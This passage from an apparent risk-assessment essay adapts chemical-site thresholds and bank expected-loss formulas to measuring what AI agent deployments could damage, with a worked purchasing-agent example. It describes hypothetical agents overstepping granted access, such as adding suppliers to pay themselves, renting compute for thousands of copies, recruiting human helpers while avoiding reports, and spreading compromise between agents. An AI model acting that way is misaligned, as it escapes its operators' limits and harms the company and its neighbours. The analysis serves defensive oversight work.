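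One reply is that acting through people is slower and easier to interrupt. The vehicle recalls offer some evidence that it is slower. Waymo's restrictions reached 3,791 cars in a day because the company could command them directly. Fiat Chrysler had to rely on owners to install an update from a USB drive or visit a dealer. By its October 2015 report, 38% of the vehicles (537,305 of 1,416,376) had been repaired. A year after the recall, 80% had been. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since the phone company had already blocked long-range attacks and owners had less reason to hurry. Still, it suggests that getting a million people to do something takes months, even when a large company asks them to for their own safety.

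There is less evidence on interruption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes catastrophe as a sequence of steps and notes that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that route, though other routes may remain. A person who has to carry out a step can refuse or report it, which adds a chance to block it. The woman in the fraud case sent the money, and none of these sources measures how often people refuse or report.

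The more people an agent needs to help it, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose that each person it contacts has a 1% chance of helping and a 1% chance of reporting the request. To find one helper, the agent has to contact about 100 people, and there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them reports it. To find 100 helpers, it has to contact about 10,000 people, and the chance that nobody reports it is practically zero. Interruption is therefore a good defence against a plan that needs many helpers, but a much weaker one if a single person can do the damage.

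A single control-room operator can open the chlorine tank's valve as quickly as the software can, and may do so on the AI system's advice without suspicion if that advice has always been good. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI's command of language can embed it more deeply among people and institutions than its designers expect, and that failures often come from drawing a system's boundary too narrowly. If the operator normally enters whatever settings the AI system recommends, an inspector should count the whole tank in the system's inventory, even though the system has no direct connection to the valve.

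## Combining the measures for one deployment

An inspector who has measured all five quantities has five figures in different units. Chemical regulators combine different substances with a summation rule, which the EU (2012) wrote into the Seveso III Directive for sites where every substance is below its own threshold. The operator divides each quantity by its threshold and adds the fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

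If the total is 1 or more, the site has the same duties as one that exceeds a single threshold. Suppose a site holds chlorine, ammonia and bromine. The EU thresholds for bromine are 20 and 100 tonnes.

| Substance | Stock | Fraction of lower threshold | Fraction of upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 6 tonnes | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Ammonia | 20 tonnes | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Bromine | 5 tonnes | 0.25 | 0.05 |
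| Total | | 1.25 | 0.39 |

The site is in the lower tier, although no single substance would have put it there. Operators do the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the duties apply if any total reaches 1. Potassium nitrate counts towards the physical total but not the health total, because it feeds fires but isn't a toxic gas.

Addition works for these substances because those counted in the same total cause a similar kind of harm independently of each other. If a chlorine tank and an ammonia tank both leak, their harms add up, but having more chlorine doesn't make the ammonia more poisonous.

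### Why a sum doesn't work for AI

The amount at risk depends on the number of instances multiplied by the access each one has, so adding the two measures can give the wrong result. Suppose a regulator set thresholds of 100 instances and $100,000 of access per instance, divided each measure by its threshold, and regulated any deployment whose results added up to 1 or more. A company running 100 instances with no access to anything would score 1 and have to comply, with nothing at risk. A company running 40 instances, each in charge of its own $50,000 account, would score 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and be exempt, with $2 million at risk.

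An agent can also turn one measured resource into another. It can spend money on processors or use a password to get access to more money, whereas ammonia in a tank can't become chlorine. Adding a dollar of funds to the computing it could buy would count the dollar twice, but leaving out the computing would not show what the agent could do with the dollar.

Some published scores for AI agents add their factors anyway. One, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, builds on the usual 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws. According to the security company Spektion, an assessor rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, such as autonomy, and adds the ratings. A higher total raises the flaw's score more. A flaw that scores 6 in ordinary software would score 8 in an agent with a factor total of 5, if attackers were already using the flaw and nobody had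 mitigated it.

An agent that scores 1 on five factors and 0 on the other five gets the same total as an agent that scores 0.5 on all ten, though they could do very different damage. OWASP's guide includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales. On an ordinal scale, 1 ranks above 0.5 but isn't necessarily twice as bad.

An average score can be low even when one hazard is serious. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates agents from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, including blast radius and reversibility. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 averages 1.17, which would normally be low. The framework still puts it in the high tier, because a single 3 is enough. This is a sensible way to decide which agents need strict controls, but it puts an agent with one 3 in the same tier as an agent with twelve.

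### A formula from bank lending

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, multiply instead of adding. They adapt the formula that banks use for the expected loss on a loan:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover. Exposure at default is the amount the borrower owes on defaulting, and it plays the part of the hazard inventory. The version for AI agents is

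expected harm = PHA × SGH × BR

where PHA is the probability of harmful action, SGH the severity given harm, and BR the blast radius.

A bank counts part of a customer's unused credit as exposure, because customers in trouble tend to borrow more before they default. Suppose a customer has borrowed $40,000 and could borrow another $60,000. With a credit conversion factor of 50%, the exposure is $40,000 + 0.5 × $60,000 = $70,000. If the customer has a 2% chance of defaulting and the bank would lose 45% of the exposure in a default, the expected loss is $630.

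Nagaraj and Lee propose a similar *capability conversion factor* for dormant permissions, which an agent holds but doesn't normally use. An attacker who takes control of the agent may use them, so they count towards the blast radius in proportion to the factor.

Severity depends on how much of the harm people can undo:

SGH = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

Here ψ is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If staff catch 80% of bad payments in time and recover half of those, ψ is 40% and the company loses 60% of the money on average.

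The probability of harmful action depends on how many steps the agent takes before someone reviews its work:

PHA = 1 − (1 − h)^T

where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T the number of steps. With h = 0.001 and T = 1,000, PHA is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%.

Doubling T always less than doubles this probability, although Nagaraj and Lee remark that it raises the probability "super-linearly" when h is small. If x is the chance of getting through T steps without a harmful action, the probability of harm is 1 − x for T steps and 1 − x² for 2T steps. Since 1 − x² = (1 − x)(1 + x) and x is less than 1, the probability rises by a factor of 1 + x, which is less than 2. Going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 raises it from 63% to 86%. Going from 10 to 20 nearly doubles it, from 1.00% to 1.98%. The increase could be faster than linear if h rose during the task, for example after an attacker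 had taken control, but the formula assumes that h is constant.

Multiplying the averages of the three factors can badly understate the expected harm, because the factors tend to rise together. A single attack can make harmful actions more likely, hide them from the people who would repair the damage, and expose more of the system. Suppose each factor is 1 on half of all days and 3 on the rest. Each averages 2, so the product of the averages is 8. But if all three are high on the same days, their product averages (1 + 27)/2 = 14. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a customer-service agent, multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. Attacks occurred in 3% of all sessions and in 98% of the worst 1%.

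A single accident can be far worse than the average, so expected harm isn't an upper bound. The same formula gives an upper bound if the inspector assumes that the harmful action happens, that nobody can undo it, and that every dormant permission is used. PHA and the conversion factor are then 1 and ψ is 0. The formula reduces to the largest possible magnitude times the full blast radius, which is the k × Q of the inequality for hazard inventories.

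### A list instead of one number

The formula has to produce a separate result for each kind of harm. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a single session could leak passwords, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation. They see no defensible exchange rate between these harms, and argue that putting one in the formula only hides a value judgement. Banks don't have this problem because they measure both their losses and the capital they hold against them in money, whereas a financial reserve that could cover a lost payment couldn't make leaked data private again.

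Wisakanto and colleagues take the opposite approach, placing each risk in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, often an order of magnitude wide, and combining the results in a report card. This makes a long list of risks easier to manage, but the definitions of the bands still contain the exchange rate. If the same band covers ten deaths and $100 million of damage, for example, whoever defined it has in effect priced a death at $10 million.

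Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk-management standards don't require a single figure. They warn that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision, and they list as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole AI system unacceptable.

An operator still has to decide whether to run the system. They can do this without converting the measures to a common unit by setting a limit for each measure and rejecting any deployment that exceeds one. The Seveso rule works this way, so a site can't offset a high health total with a low environmental one. Muruaga's gateway, which limits what sub-agents can reach, similarly has six separate ceilings, including one for irreversible effects and one for computing costs, and an agent can't trade one for another.

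### Deployments that share a model

Separate deployments normally don't all fail on the same day, but they might if they use the same model, because a faulty update or an attack that works on one copy could affect them all. An inspector therefore also needs a list that totals the entries for each kind of harm across all deployments that share a model.

Nagaraj and Lee show why a larger number of agents doesn't solve this problem. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a shared failure that costs every agent 1 unit, on top of unrelated losses that average 0.15 units per agent. The expected loss is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18 units. In a very large fleet the unrelated losses average out, but the shared failure doesn't. The worst 5% of outcomes include every shared failure, so 3/5 of them involve one, and the average loss in those outcomes is

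(0.03 / 0.05) × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75

Adding more agents can't reduce that figure. In the paper's simulation, a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 to cover its losses 99% of the time. The reserve fell to $153 per agent with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 per agent when all 256 ran on the same model.

These amounts illustrate the argument and aren't estimates for any real system. Nagaraj and Lee chose all their parameters, including how strongly the agents' failures correlate, and say calibrating them is an unsolved problem.

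There is some evidence that agents on one model do make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.68 between forecasting agents that ran on the same model, and 0.40 between agents on different ones. For N agents with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent agents is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Ten agents on one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and ten on different models to about 2.2. A market of ten agents on one model was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

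Using models from several developers may help less than hoped. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models that found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The forecasting result probably overstates the problem, because an unexpected event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction. Forecasting errors also differ from harmful actions, and none of these studies measured how often separate deployments cause accidents together.

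*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 agents that build portfolios by different methods. It warns that if the agents share a model, their apparent variety could become "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models and mixing in conventional software, whose results don't depend on a language model.

Agents on different models can also need a combined list if they can send each other messages, because checking only the systems they share can miss the risk of a large outbreak. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, each compromised agent compromised an average of 0.8 others through shared systems, so outbreaks died out. When agents could also persuade each other through messages, the average rose by 0.4 to 1.2, and a large outbreak reached 31% of the fleet.

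### The inventory of a purchasing agent

Suppose the company with the chlorine, ammonia and bromine uses AI agents to buy its supplies. The agents run on Llama 3.1 405B, so we can reuse the earlier estimates. Everything else about this deployment is invented.

The company rents eight processors and runs 20 instances. Each instance has a prepaid card, which the finance department tops up to $3,000 every Monday. The cards work only at 150 approved suppliers. The instances order through the suppliers' websites, which accept no other form of payment from them, and a firewall blocks all other sites. The instances can read the suppliers' bank details and edit the order records, which the company backs up every night. They control no machinery, but they can order chlorine from one supplier, whose contract allows up to 2 tonnes a week.

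The inspector could organise the inspection with the template in *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), a bill of materials for AI agents that lists an agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval rules and links to other agents. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents, seven of which combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. The template allows "unknown" as an answer, and an inspector who wants a ceiling has to treat that answer as the worst case. *Recursive Governance* (2026) counts the tools registered to an agent, not how often the agent uses them, which also suits a ceiling because an accident can involve a tool the agent has never used before.

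| Quantity | Amount | How the inspector measures it | What it limits, and for whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | developer's published figure | nothing |
| Instances | 20 running, room for about 64 | scheduler logs, eight copies per processor | how many tasks can go wrong at once |
| Access | bank details of 150 suppliers, order records, 150 websites | permission list, firewall rules, security tests | for suppliers, how many sets of bank details can leak; for the company, the loss of one day's order records |
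| Money | $60,000 | card balances and terms | the company's direct loss on purchases in a week |
| Physical equipment | no machinery; 2 tonnes of chlorine a week on top of 6 | control-system map, supply contract, weekly stock check | for neighbours, the chlorine that a leak could release: 8 tonnes |

The $60,000 is 20 × $3,000, because each instance has its own payment card. The order records don't multiply this way, since 20 instances can delete them only once. The hardware could run 44 more instances, but they would have no cards.

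The training compute is still worth recording alongside the model's name and version, because these details help the inspector find other deployments to count with this one. If the company's customer-service agents also run on Llama and can issue $25,000 of refunds a week, one faulty update could cost the company $85,000 across both deployments.

Expected harm is much lower than the ceiling. Suppose the agents make 1,000 purchases a week, each with a one in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong and emptying a card. With ψ at 40%, the expected weekly loss is

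0.63 × 0.6 × $3,000 ≈ $1,140

or about one-fiftieth of the $60,000. The formula counts only one harmful action, however many there are. On average there is one a week, so if each emptied a different card, the expected loss would be $1,800.

These limits cover only what the agents do with their money and access. If the agents stopped ordering materials and the factory ran out, the company could lose far more than $60,000.

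### One more permission

Suppose the purchasing manager is tired of approving new suppliers and lets the agents add them to the list. Three other systems use that list. The card company uses it to decide whom the cards can pay, and the firewall uses it to decide which websites to allow. The accounts software automatically pays invoices of up to $10,000 from any supplier on it, with a total limit of $400,000 a week.

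| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 405B | any model the agents can rent |
| Instances | about 64 | about 8,000 more for a week |
| Suppliers whose bank details could leak | 150 | 150 |
| Websites | 150 | any site the agents add |
| Money the company could lose in a week | $60,000 | $460,000 |
| Chlorine on site | 8 tonnes | 30 tonnes |

Besides emptying the cards, the agents could add a supplier under their own control and send 40 invoices of $10,000 each. They could also add a cloud company and spend $460,000 on renting about 1,000 processors for a week, at $2.74 an hour each. That would be enough to run about 8,000 copies of Llama, well above the 463 agents in Crawley and Tanaka's illustration of a population that could sustain itself. The agents could instead rent a different model, to which the inspector's security tests would not apply.

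The agents could buy chlorine from new suppliers with no weekly limit. The limit would then be the storage space on site, assumed to be 30 tonnes in this example. Holding that much would put the company in the upper Seveso tier, which starts at 25 tonnes. The worst cases in the table can't all happen together, because money the agents spend on one isn't available for the others.

Expected harm rises as well. If a harmful action has a 10% chance of exploiting the accounts software, the conversion factor is 0.1 and the blast radius is $3,000 + 0.1 × $400,000 = $43,000. The expected weekly loss rises from $1,140 to about $16,300. Under a targeted attack, the factor might be close to 1, which would make the expected weekly loss about $153,000.

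The agents' rating under Liu and colleagues' method wouldn't change, because authority to carry out transactions already put them in the high tier. Liu and colleagues do tell users to reassess an agent whenever its tools or capabilities change. Dutta and Moharir's program compares two versions of an agent's bill of materials. It correctly identified the type of all 33 changes they made to their files, such as adding a tool or removing an approval rule. It would detect the new permission here if someone recorded it. But to find the $400,000, the inspector would also have to know that the accounts software uses the supplier list.

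Checking the invoices after payment wouldn't lower the ceiling, because the money might already be gone. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about irreversible transfers of at least $50,000. In their example, these happen in about 0.6% of sessions, so the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is at least $29,700. The company is willing to accept only $2,500, and no amount of later review or recovery can bring the average down to that. The proof assumes that reviewers can't stop a transfer before it happens, and Nagaraj and Lee say the result is weaker if reviewers sometimes can.

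Removing the permission would restore the original figures. The company could get almost the same result by giving the firewall and the accounts software their own supplier lists, which the agents can't edit. The agents could still add a supplier, but they couldn't open its website to place an order or get the accounts software to pay its invoices.
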